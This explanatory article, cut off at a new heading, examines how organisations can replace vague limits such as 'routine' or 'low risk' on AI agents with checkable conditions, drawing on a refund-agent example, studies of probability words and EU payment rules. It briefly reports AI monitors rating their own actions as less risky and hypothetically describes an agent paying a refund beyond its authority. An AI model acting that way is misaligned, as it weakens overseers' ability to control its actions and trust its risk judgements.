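# Turning "Routine", "Simple" and "Low Risk" into Checkable Limits on AI Agents

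## What it means to limit an AI agent's authority

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as paying a refund or changing a customer's record. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text for people to act on, an agent acts directly on other systems, so the organisation that runs it has to decide beforehand on the agent's permission, meaning what it may do without asking a person. Organisations often state this permission in a single word, saying that the agent may handle the "routine", "simple" or "low-risk" cases and staff will take the others.

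The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on how to define an agent, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. Both descriptions include acting, which is what makes limits necessary, because a bad plan does little harm if it never reaches another system.

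### How a proposed action reaches another system

A language model on its own produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a list of tools with a description of each. A shop's agent might have tools to look up an order, read the returns log and pay a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the necessary details, such as the order number and the amount. Other software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

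Each of these is a tool call, a single request by an agent to another system to read, write, send or pay something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both harmless reads and payments as tool calls because both need permission, even though their consequences differ. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which act rather than look things up.

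Between the model's request and the system that carries it out there is room for a check. The enforcement point is the software outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each tool call. A $30 refund would pass through it like this:

1. The model reads the customer's message and calls the order system to look up the purchase.
2. It then proposes a call to the payment tool, with the order number and the amount of $30.
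3. The enforcement point compares that call with the shop's rules and with the shop's own records.
4. If the rules permit the refund, the payment system receives the call and pays. If they do not, the payment system never receives it, and the case goes to a member of staff.

In this arrangement, the model can propose a payment but cannot make one. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), an article from a company that sells login and permission software, recommends also keeping credentials away from the model and having the surrounding software fetch a short-lived one for each approved call. The article acknowledges that many real systems instead pass keys directly to the tools.

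A system can have a rule without enforcing it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft for an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu describe the common mistake of assuming that a system holding the rules will apply them in all circumstances. They also argue that the system should refuse an action when a check cannot finish, for instance during a network outage.

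An approval can also stop being valid before the action is carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. Before the order is submitted, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. Software that treats the queued order as already approved will submit it under an authorisation that no longer holds. The same problem arises when a refund waits overnight and the customer's bank reverses the original payment in the meantime.

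### Capability, access and authority

An agent's capability is what it can do, its access is what its credentials let it reach, and its authority is what the organisation has permitted it to do. People easily confuse the three because they usually coincide in a well-run office.

Auth0 describes a hypothetical support agent whose capability and access exceed its authority. The agent is meant to issue small goodwill refunds under a narrow policy. The billing system offers only one kind of write permission, so the developers grant it, which also lets the agent issue refunds of any size, change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. A user asks for a full refund on an order worth $10,000, and the agent pays it. The agent was capable of processing the refund and its credential worked, but it had authority only for small refunds, and no software checked the refund against that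 limit. Auth0 has a product to sell, but nothing unusual has to go wrong for this to happen.

Researchers describe this gap between capability and authority in several ways. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token, which gives it access to a system, and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the tools available show what an agent can invoke, while authorisation governs what it may do. According to Bucci and Lu, without explicit controls there is no separation between capability and authority, and the system acts to the limit of what it can do. Good test results therefore do not settle what an agent is authorised to do. Even if a test shows that an agent calculates refunds correctly, the shop still has to decide which refunds it wants paid without human review.

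That decision seems to be where organisations get stuck. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook that draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, reports that organisations grasp what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should have authority to do in context. It offers these definitions:

- **Autonomy** is the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without real-time human direction.
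- **Authority** is the set of permissions to act, such as reading, writing or transacting across systems. It includes acting on the organisation's behalf and, where the organisation explicitly grants it, making binding commitments.
- **Boundaries** are the explicit limits of intended use, including prohibited actions and the triggers for escalation.

Terminology still varies. IMDA groups "authority" and "capabilities" together as the agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and its permissions for them. The World Economic Forum's wording is more useful here because it treats boundaries separately. The Forum has organisations record these boundaries in a written authorisation profile for each deployment. A refund agent's authority might be to read orders and pay refunds in the shop's name. Its autonomy might cover which records it consults and in what order. "Routine" belongs under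 boundaries because it is meant to specify which refunds the agent may pay on its own.

A boundary can define exactly what results an agent may produce and still let the agent choose the steps. For example, a shop can define exactly which refunds the agent may pay and still let it work out from a rambling complaint which order the customer means. An agent limited in this way is still more than a script. The Forum considers a job suited to an agent if someone can define success without specifying every step, and it classes fully scripted work as ordinary automation.

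### How organisations limit their staff

Organisations had to limit the authority they delegated long before they had software agents. They usually set spending limits and sign-off levels by seniority. A clerk may approve spending up to one amount, a manager up to a higher one, and anything larger needs approval from someone more senior.

US government purchasing sets strict limits on authority. Under *1.602-1 Authority* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for this purchasing, the officers who sign contracts can bind the government only to the extent of the authority delegated to them. Whoever appoints them must give them clear written instructions on the limits, and information on those limits must be readily available to the public and agency staff. A commitment beyond the limits does not bind the government, so the supplier who relied on it carries the risk. The employee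 who made it faces discipline.

The Ritz-Carlton hotel chain sets looser limits for its staff. According to the Ritz-Carlton Leadership Center's *The Power of Empowerment*, staff at any level may spend up to a set amount per incident to put things right for a guest, without approval from above. Hyken, in *Empowerment Lesson From the Ritz-Carlton*, gives the amount as $2,000, and an undated article on the trade site 4Hoteliers reports a higher limit of $5,000 for managers. The chain fixes the amount but leaves staff to decide almost entirely how to use it. A housekeeper, for example, has to judge how to make up for a guest's spoiled evening. The company intends staff to have this discretion, and says the amount matters less than the trust it shows.

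Both arrangements depend on more than the number. Shajari lists other checks on an employee's discretion, including professional judgement, supervision, separation of duties and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation. An employee may have the technical means and formal permission to do something and still refrain because it would be wrong in the circumstances. A hotel can leave "put things right" undefined because these checks also constrain what its employees do.

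### Why an agent needs more exact limits

Some of these safeguards have a software equivalent. Shajari points out that separation of duties can become an independent approval step, and a supervisor's intervention can become a required human sign-off. Fear of dismissal has no software equivalent. The World Economic Forum compares deploying an agent to taking on a new employee, but says the comparison is only structural because an agent lacks clear legal status, moral responsibility and a reputation to protect.

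Judgement is harder to assess. Agents built on current language models can read context and ask questions. This makes them a partial exception to Bucci and Lu's claim that automated systems do not replicate a human delegate's ability to interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask about it or decline to act. But a shop cannot count on an agent to ask in the right cases. Auth0 notes that two runs of the same prompt on the same data can produce different sequences of tool calls, so an agent that stops to ask in one run may go ahead without asking in the next.

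Misreading an instruction can do more harm when an agent does it, because agents work faster than people. A new clerk who misunderstands "routine" will pay a few wrong refunds before a colleague notices, while an agent can process the whole queue first. IMDA warns that agents decide too quickly for overseers to catch unauthorised actions before they do harm. Requiring a person to approve every action is a poor remedy, because constant requests cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right.

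The problem grows when an organisation runs many copies of one agent, because they share a model and a set of instructions and are likely to make the same mistakes. Ten clerks will read "routine" in slightly different ways, so their mistakes will partly differ. The World Economic Forum makes the related point that a single weakness in a shared model can spread across all of an organisation's agents at once.

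Zhou and Zhang explain that a user typically states a goal and the agent chooses the specific operations as it gathers information. Different ways of reaching the same goal can involve different data and have different effects outside the organisation, and permission for one does not necessarily cover another. For example, an agent told to settle a complaint might pay a refund, send a replacement or issue a voucher. In an open question to the public, Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

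*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that instructions in natural language will remain necessary but should be compiled into a policy that people can review. It recommends permissions that specify the resource, the allowed operation, bounds on values, an expiry date and any required approval.

### A shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop tells its agent to "handle routine refunds and pass on the rest". The agent can read customers' messages, look up orders, check the warehouse's log of returned goods and pay refunds. Most requests are easy to handle, but two that arrive on the same morning are difficult.

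One customer says that a $35 kettle arrived cracked and that she has thrown it away, and she attaches a photograph. The amount is small and breakages happen every week, but the warehouse has no returned kettle, and the only evidence comes from the person asking for the money. Another customer has sent back an unopened $1,400 camera within the return period, and the warehouse has logged its arrival. Only the amount is unusual. The kettle request could count as routine because it is small and common, and the camera request because the records support it. Two sensible employees could disagree about both, and the instruction gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

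The shop needs to replace "routine" with observable conditions. An observable condition is a statement about a case that someone can check when the agent acts, using a source the agent does not write. Everyone who checks it must get the same answer. "The warehouse log shows that the item came back" meets this definition. "The customer seems honest" does not, because two people may answer differently. "The customer will not ask again next month" fails because nobody can check it in time. "The agent's case note says that the item came back" fails because the agent writes the note, and a misread message or a persuasive customer could lead it to record a return that never happened.

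Escalation means handing a case to a person because a condition failed or because the software could not check it. If the warehouse log is offline, the camera refund goes to a staff member, even though the camera may be on the shelf.

Conditions can sort cases wrongly in two ways. In a wrongly admitted case, they let the agent act alone when a person should have seen the case. In a needlessly escalated case, they send a person something the agent could safely have handled. Both differ from mistakes in carrying out the task, such as paying $350 instead of $35. The agent may do everything correctly and stay within its permission in a wrongly admitted case. Bucci and Lu observe that a system acting within its authorised scope can still produce bad outcomes if that scope was poorly defined.

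Wrongly admitted cases are also harder to notice than needlessly escalated ones. Staff can count the needless escalations in their queue, but a wrongly admitted case looks like any other paid refund, and the shop may learn of it months later or never. Needless escalation takes up staff time and can also make review less careful. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals once there are more cases than people can review with care, so a tired reviewer who sees too many harmless refunds can end up approving a harmful one.

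In the kettle example, reducing one error increases the other. If the shop requires a warehouse record for every refund, an honest customer with a broken kettle has to wait for a member of staff. If the shop drops that requirement for cheap items, she gets her money at once, but so does someone who sends a photograph of another person's cracked kettle. The order and the warehouse log look the same in both cases, so a condition that relies only on those records can't distinguish the two customers.

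## Why "routine", "simple" and "low risk" fail as limits

The shop's cracked kettle and returned camera can each count as "routine" because the word has more than one meaning. "Simple" and "low risk" are also ambiguous, and they have other weaknesses that remain even after everyone agrees on what they mean.

### Several properties in one word

"Routine" can mean that a task comes up often, that staff know it well, that a fixed procedure governs it, or that little depends on it. Many office tasks have all four properties, so the word usually causes no trouble. The properties come apart in a monthly payroll run worth a million dollars, which is frequent, familiar and fully scripted, although an error in it could leave a whole workforce unpaid. Other tasks combine them differently:

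| Task | Frequent | Familiar | Fixed procedure | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payroll run of $1 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing a customer's email address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refunding a $35 kettle that the customer threw away | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recalling a faulty product | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refunding $5 in a currency new to the shop | No | No | No | Yes |

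Changing the email address on an account is easy to mistake for a routine task. Staff may do it dozens of times a week, but whoever controls the address can usually reset the password and take over the account.

A manager who lets an agent handle "routine" tasks probably wants the stakes to be low and treats a task's frequency as a sign that they are. Frequency is better evidence about the error rate than about the stakes, because staff who have done something a thousand times know roughly how often it goes wrong. They may still know little about rare large losses, and an unnoticed error has more chances to repeat in a frequent task.

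"Simple" can mean that a task takes few steps, needs little thought or is easy to reverse. Deleting a customer's account takes one tool call, but the shop may never recover the data. Splitting a refund between two cards and a gift voucher takes several calls and some arithmetic, but staff can correct a mistake the next day. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from the rules that developers write for language models. A model told to "minimize harm" may count only physical injury, or also emotional and reputational harm, and may switch between the two readings unpredictably.

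### No natural cut-off

Suppose the shop decides that "routine" refers only to the amount of money. A $20 refund is then clearly routine and a $20,000 refund clearly is not, but somewhere between them employees will hesitate. Philosophers call a word with such borderline cases vague. The sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand, shows why the boundary is so hard to find. Taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap, so by repeating the step one can argue that a single grain is a heap. The argument works equally well on refunds:

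1. A refund of $20 is routine.
2. If a refund of some amount is routine, a refund one dollar larger is routine too.
3. Therefore, after 19,980 such steps, a refund of $20,000 is routine.

Both premises look true, and the conclusion is absurd. Some philosophers reply that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies. Others hold that "routine" becomes less true by degrees, or that it is neither true nor false of borderline cases. The shop can set a limit of $100 without choosing between these theories. A $101 refund is hardly riskier than a $100 one, but everyone can check which side of the limit a refund falls on.

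The paradox can arise in practice when an agent judges new cases by how similar they are to old ones. The agent may approve $110 because $100 was fine, then $120 because $110 was, and nobody can identify the step where it went wrong.

Amazon's return policy requires items to be in "unused condition", a phrase that, unlike a dollar amount, provides no scale on which to mark a limit. A customer might return a jacket after trying it on, wearing it indoors for an hour with the tags attached, or wearing it to dinner. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses the requirement as an example of wording that supports different but defensible conclusions.

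### Low risk to whom, and over how many cases

A common way to define risk is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. If *p* is the probability that an action causes a loss and *s* is the size of that loss, the expected loss is *p* × *s*, the average loss per action over a very long run. Two actions can have the same expected loss and very different worst cases:

| | Paying a small refund | Changing a supplier's bank details |
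|---|---|---|
| Probability of a loss (*p*) | 5 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Size of the loss (*s*) | $20 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss (*p* × *s*) | $1 | $1 |
| Likely result of 1,000 actions | About 50 losses, roughly $1,000 in all | 99% chance of no loss, 1% chance of losing $100,000 or more |

A large retailer could treat the two actions alike, because it can absorb a loss of $100,000 and makes enough such changes for its losses to average out. The same loss might close a small shop. An instruction to handle "low-risk" actions doesn't specify whether the agent should judge risk by the average loss or the worst case.

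A risk rating can hide this difference even when it mentions both probability and severity. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), a study of agents' risky tool calls, uses a rubric that runs from 3 for certainly no risk down to 0 for likely severe risk. Behaviour that "likely" led to mild harm scores 1, and so does behaviour that "possibly" led to severe harm. That may be acceptable for comparing agents in a test, but a shop that allowed every action scoring 1 would allow both kinds of behaviour.

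Risk also depends on how many times an agent acts. If one change of bank details has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a loss, then 100,000 changes have about a 63% chance of causing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. An auditor can therefore be right to call a year of changes high risk even if a clerk correctly calls each one low risk. Copies of one agent also tend to make the same mistakes, so losses may occur together.

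The phrase also leaves out who bears the harm. If the agent wrongly refuses to refund the $1,400 camera, the shop keeps the customer's money. The phrase leaves out the comparison too. The refund may be low risk compared with the shop's other refunds, with what a tired clerk would do, or with leaving the customer to wait. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser et al., 2026) describes a milder case of missing context. When someone asks a university help desk for access to "our GitLab", a system for storing code, the right server depends on who is asking. Help-desk staff can look that person up in a directory, but an agent has no directory for looking up which comparison its manager had in mind.

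### How differently people read words for risk

In March 1951 American intelligence officials issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls telling a senior State Department reader that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the reader, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had worked on the text together and agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed while working on the text.

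In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark later surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who assigned a probability, in steps of ten points, to each of 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Sixteen expressions met this standard, including "probably" and "unlikely". For "serious possibility", only 49% of the analysts' answers fell within that range. Words for quantity did worse, with 30% of respondents rejecting "limited" as unmeasurable and 47% rejecting "considerable". The "low" in "low risk" seems closer to these words than to "probably".

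The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tried to solve the problem with a published scale. On it, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood the terms that way. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered, and asked what probability its authors had in mind. The volunteers worked under one of four conditions:

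- no guidance on the terms;
- access to the IPCC's scale at the click of a button;
- the IPCC's numerical range beside the term in every sentence;
- a narrower range beside the term in every sentence.

A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the IPCC's scale barely helped. Among readers who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of readers without it. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

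*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages, with readers taking the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The study drew almost 11,000 valid responses. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of readers understood the terms correctly without numbers in the sentences and 40% with them. Budescu suggested that readers' own opinions of the event may explain the remaining errors. In a later summary of the study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) warns of an "illusion of communication" when people underestimate how much such interpretations vary.

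Putting a number in the instruction itself will probably help an organisation more than defining "low risk" in a glossary. The experiments may understate the difficulty, because readers can place probability terms on a scale from 0 to 100, while "routine" and "simple" have no such scale. But staff who work with one policy every day might agree more closely than members of the public reading about the climate. A shop can check this by giving several employees the same cases to sort.

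### How language models read the same words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign numbers to 11 probability expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and mostly gave similar but somewhat higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 out of 100 for the models and 37 for people.

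The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent but increased disagreement between models.

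Knowing what a word means to people doesn't ensure that a model uses it accurately about its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values people assign to 115 expressions and used them to convert models' hedged answers into numbers. They checked whether these numbers predicted which answers were correct. With two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the method beat chance in seven of eight tests and did worse than chance in the other, which tested GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

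Models disagree more about policy wording than about probability words. He and colleagues had five openly available models judge whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the written principles for Anthropic's model Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The rule to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", which is similar to "stick to low-risk cases", was among the five that caused the most disagreement. Telling every model to interpret a rule the same way, for example narrowly, could reduce the disagreement, but how well this worked depended on the rule.

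Borkakoty and colleagues ran the closest test to the shop's problem. They built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's policy, paired each with ten simulated customers to make 400 scenarios, and had four models act as the service agent. An agent could grant a full or partial refund, offer a gift card or replacement, refuse, or escalate. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. When the researchers ran the same model repeatedly, pairs of runs agreed 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

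These figures come from cases that the researchers chose for their ambiguity, so agreement would be far higher in a shop's ordinary queue. Some of the variation comes from the simulated conversations, which differ from run to run, and none of the four models is among today's strongest. But better models may not remove the problem, because two people who saw only the tasks and the policy also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agent a fixed rule for each ambiguity, its score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

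### An agent that sets its own limit

An agent permitted to handle routine refunds has to decide whether each refund is routine before paying it, so it decides the limits of its own authority. The software at the enforcement point cannot check that decision, because the order system and the warehouse log have no field for "routine". At most, it can check that the agent labelled the refund routine.

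Some existing systems work much like this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and permission decisions by a language model. Tests of agents call for the same kind of judgement. The prompt in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tells the model to ask a person only if an action is "materially risky", and lists signs such as "costly" and "sensitive" that also need interpreting. *DelegationBench* (2026) asks whether an instruction leaves an action "sufficiently authorized". Measuring how well models answer such questions is useful, but an organisation that puts the same wording into a live agent lets the model decide the extent of its own authority.

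A limit such as "low risk" can shift without anyone deciding to change it. In the return scenarios of Borkakoty and colleagues, agents told to be very helpful refused fewer requests than agents told to be direct, in all four models. A manager who changes the agent's tone may therefore change which refunds it pays. Replacing the model may have a similar effect. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes risk attitudes that stay fairly stable within most models but differ between models and generations.

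Models may also judge their own actions leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares how risky models rate an action when it is hypothetical and when the test attributes it to them. The subtitle, "When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves", indicates that they give lower risk ratings to actions attributed to them.

Writing the limit down does not solve this if a model still has to interpret it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), on military agents, argues that even where developers write explicit code for when to seek human input, a language model would have to interpret what the code requires. That is true of a condition such as "if the refund is unusual", but ordinary software can check "if the refund exceeds $100" by comparing two numbers, without using the model.

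*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, however well it behaves, and leaving the policy to an authorised person. A capable model may judge refunds better than the clerk it replaces, and the shop can still use that judgement to choose among the actions the policy allows.

### After an incident

Suppose the refund agent pays one customer 40 refunds of $90 over a weekend, and the shop later discovers that the returned boxes contained bricks. The finance manager says 40 refunds to one person are not routine. The team that set up the agent replies that each refund was small, common and supported by a warehouse record. The log holds every amount, time and order number, but these details don't determine whether the refunds were routine. If the instruction had allowed at most two refunds per customer per month, the log would show which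 payment broke the limit.

Until somebody decides whether the agent exceeded its limit, the shop does not know what to fix. If it did, engineers need to find out why the software let the payments through. If it did not, the software worked and managers need to change the instruction. In hindsight, people will tend to blame the agent, because a case that has cost $3,600 no longer looks routine. The shop also cannot count breaches from month to month, or easily hold a supplier to a contract for an agent that handles "routine refunds".

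Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which He and colleagues discuss as a model for AI rules, American courts require a law to be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement. Written limits on US contracting officers serve the same purpose for delegated authority, because an auditor can check a commitment against them.

### What vague words are good for

People have good reasons to use these words. A team can agree on "routine refunds" in one meeting, while a list of conditions might take weeks. He and colleagues point out that lawmakers use broad wording for the same reason, since each can vote for the text with a preferred meaning in mind. Broad wording also covers cases that nobody foresaw. A request to pay a dead customer's refund to a relative may pass every limit on amounts and dates, but a clerk told to handle only routine cases would probably stop and ask.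 Legal theorists discuss this trade-off as one between rules and standards.

Exact figures can also be more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", defended phrases such as "may well" for cases where the evidence could not support a definite probability. In reporting their 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues accept that verbal terms can accommodate disagreement among experts, though they suspect that readers' interpretations vary more than the experts' opinions.

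The Yugoslavia estimate shows the problem with agreeing quickly. The Board's members agreed on a phrase but not on what it meant, and left readers to discover the disagreement. For unforeseen cases, He and colleagues argue that the value of broad wording depends on the institutions that guard against misinterpretation. Courts have appeals, precedents and records of what lawmakers intended, but a refund agent working through a queue at night may have nothing comparable.

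A vague word does less damage as a reason to stop than as a reason to act. The shop could keep its exact conditions and also tell the agent to refer anything that seems odd to staff. An agent that interprets "odd" too broadly would refer some cases needlessly. One that interprets it too narrowly would miss some strange cases, but it still could not pay a refund that the exact conditions forbid.

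## Definitions of low risk and routine already written into law and industry rules

Before an organisation writes its own conditions for "low risk" or "routine" work, it should find out whether a law or industry rule already defines those terms in a way that can be checked. If a law that covers its work contains a definition, the organisation cannot adopt a looser one. It can also borrow from rules that don't bind it, but it should consider what they were written for. For example, a shop can't settle when to skip human review by copying a rule on when banks may skip identity checks.

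EU payment law, German administrative law, the EU's AI Act and industry rules for managing IT systems all define what counts as "low risk" or "routine". None of these definitions covers when a shop's AI agent may pay an ordinary refund on its own, but each shows a different way to replace a vague word with a checkable limit.

### Low-risk payments in the EU

When a customer in the EU pays online, the payment provider, usually a bank or card company, normally has to apply strong customer authentication. This means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password, something the customer has, such as a phone, and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists the exemptions. Article 18 lets a provider skip the check for a remote payment "posing a low level of risk", and a payment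 qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.
- The amount is no higher than the ceiling that goes with that reference rate.
- A real-time analysis has found no abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer, unusual information about the payer's device or software, malware, known fraud scenario, abnormal location of the payer or high-risk location of the payee.

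The annex sets three ceilings, with separate reference fraud rates for card payments and credit transfers. Because the fraud rate is a share of the value paid, multiplying it by the ceiling gives the average fraud loss on a payment of that size. For a €250 card payment, this is €250 × 0.0006, or 15 cents.

| Ceiling per payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Implied loss at the ceiling, cards | Highest fraud rate, transfers | Implied loss at the ceiling, transfers |
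|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can therefore exempt card payments of up to €250, while one with a rate of 0.14% cannot use this exemption for cards at all. The implied loss is not constant across the ceilings, because a provider moving from €250 to €500 must cut its card fraud rate to a sixth, although the maximum payment only doubles. This may reflect a wish to avoid large single losses, which an average hides. "Low" also depends on the type of payment, since a €100 card payment can count as low risk at a fraud rate almost nine times the highest one allowed for a €100 transfer.

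The implied losses can understate the risk of exempted payments, because the fraud rate under Article 19 covers all remote payments of the same type, including those the provider authenticated. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of card payments in a quarter and exempts half of them by value. If fraud accounts for 0.02% of the authenticated half and 0.10% of the exempted half, the overall rate is 0.06%, and the provider can still use the €250 ceiling. The average loss on an exempted payment of €250 is then 25 cents, rather than the 15 cents implied by the overall rate. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so they can see this difference, but the limit in Article 18 applies only to the overall rate. The rate also includes money that is later recovered, so the final losses may be smaller.

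#### How the exemption lapses

A provider must report to its regulator immediately if its fraud rate exceeds the reference rate. Under Article 20, if the rate stays above it for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption at that ceiling. A provider whose card fraud rate rose from 0.009% to 0.03% and stayed there for two quarters would lose the €500 ceiling but could still exempt payments of up to €250. It could return to the higher ceiling after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it had given the regulator evidence of this.

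This definition is unusual because the limit depends on results. A payment that counts as low risk in March may not in October, even if the amount, customer and shop are the same. But six months of excess fraud can pass before the exemption lapses.

Two providers can also classify the same payment differently. A card purchase involves both the customer's provider and the shop's, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that only the provider that wants to apply the exemption needs a fraud rate below the reference rate. Whether a payment counts as "low risk" therefore depends partly on the provider's fraud record.

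#### The words that Article 18 leaves open

The list of warning signs still contains "abnormal", "unusual" and even "high-risk". Providers have to combine factors such as past spending and location into a risk score for each payment, but the regulation sets no score at which a payment becomes abnormal. Two providers may therefore differ on whether to flag a customer's first purchase from a foreign shop.

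A provider that interprets "abnormal" too loosely should see more fraud and eventually lose the exemption, which limits the damage. Auditors must also examine its method, model and reported fraud rates at least once a year, and an external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years thereafter. None of this settles a dispute about a single payment, because a quarterly fraud rate can't show whether that payment was abnormal.

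A shop could link its agent's refund limit to results in the same way. Wrongly paid refunds are hard to notice, so the shop would have to audit a sample of paid refunds to estimate what share were paid wrongly.

### Small and recurring payments

The same regulation has simpler exemptions for small payments, which use no fraud rate or risk score. Article 11 covers contactless payments in shops, and Article 16 covers remote payments:

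| | Contactless (Article 11) | Remote (Article 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single payment | €50 | €30 |
| Limit on the total of previous payments since the last authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Limit on the number of payments since the last authentication | 5 | 5 |

A payment has to meet the limit on single payments and either the limit on the running total or the limit on the number of payments. Without the running limits, anyone could split a larger sum into any number of €30 payments. The count starts again once the customer authenticates a payment. A refund agent could use the same design, with one limit on each refund and another on the total refunded to a customer since a member of staff last looked at the account.

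Even these conditions need careful reading, because Article 16 joins them as "(a) and (b) or (c)", where (a) limits the single payment, (b) the total and (c) the number of payments. The sensible grouping is "a and (b or c)". Software that used "(a and b) or c" could exempt a €5,000 payment because the customer had made only two others. Read literally, the limit on the total covers only *previous* payments, so a customer who has already spent €100 without authentication can make one more payment of €30, bringing the unauthenticated total to €130.

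Article 14 comes close to defining "routine". It covers a series of payments with the same amount and the same payee, such as a monthly subscription. The provider must authenticate the customer when the customer creates, changes or first starts the series, but may skip the check for later payments. Software can apply this rule by comparing amounts and payees, without judging whether a payment looks familiar. The exemption depends on the amount and payee staying the same and has no maximum amount, so a €2,000 monthly rent payment can qualify just as a €10 subscription can.

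#### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

These figures still apply in December 2026, but the EU is replacing the law that sets them. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote on the new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main fraud rules would start between November 2028 and January 2029.

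The Council of the European Union's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) keeps the existing grounds for exemptions from authentication, which are the level of risk and the payment's amount, recurrence and channel, and adds whether the payer is a consumer. It also makes clear that a provider can demand authentication whenever its own risk assessment calls for it, even if an exemption is available.

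The text contains no replacement for the table of ceilings and fraud rates. It gives EBA a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft technical standards, including the conditions in which a remote payment poses "a low level of risk". EBA must also specify how to analyse risk and calculate fraud rates, including how to divide fraud between the customer's provider and the shop's. Lawmakers have therefore kept the vague phrase in the law and left the numbers to a body that can revise them more easily. An organisation that borrows the €500 ceiling today should record where it came from, so it notices if EBA chooses another figure.

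### Decisions that German authorities may automate

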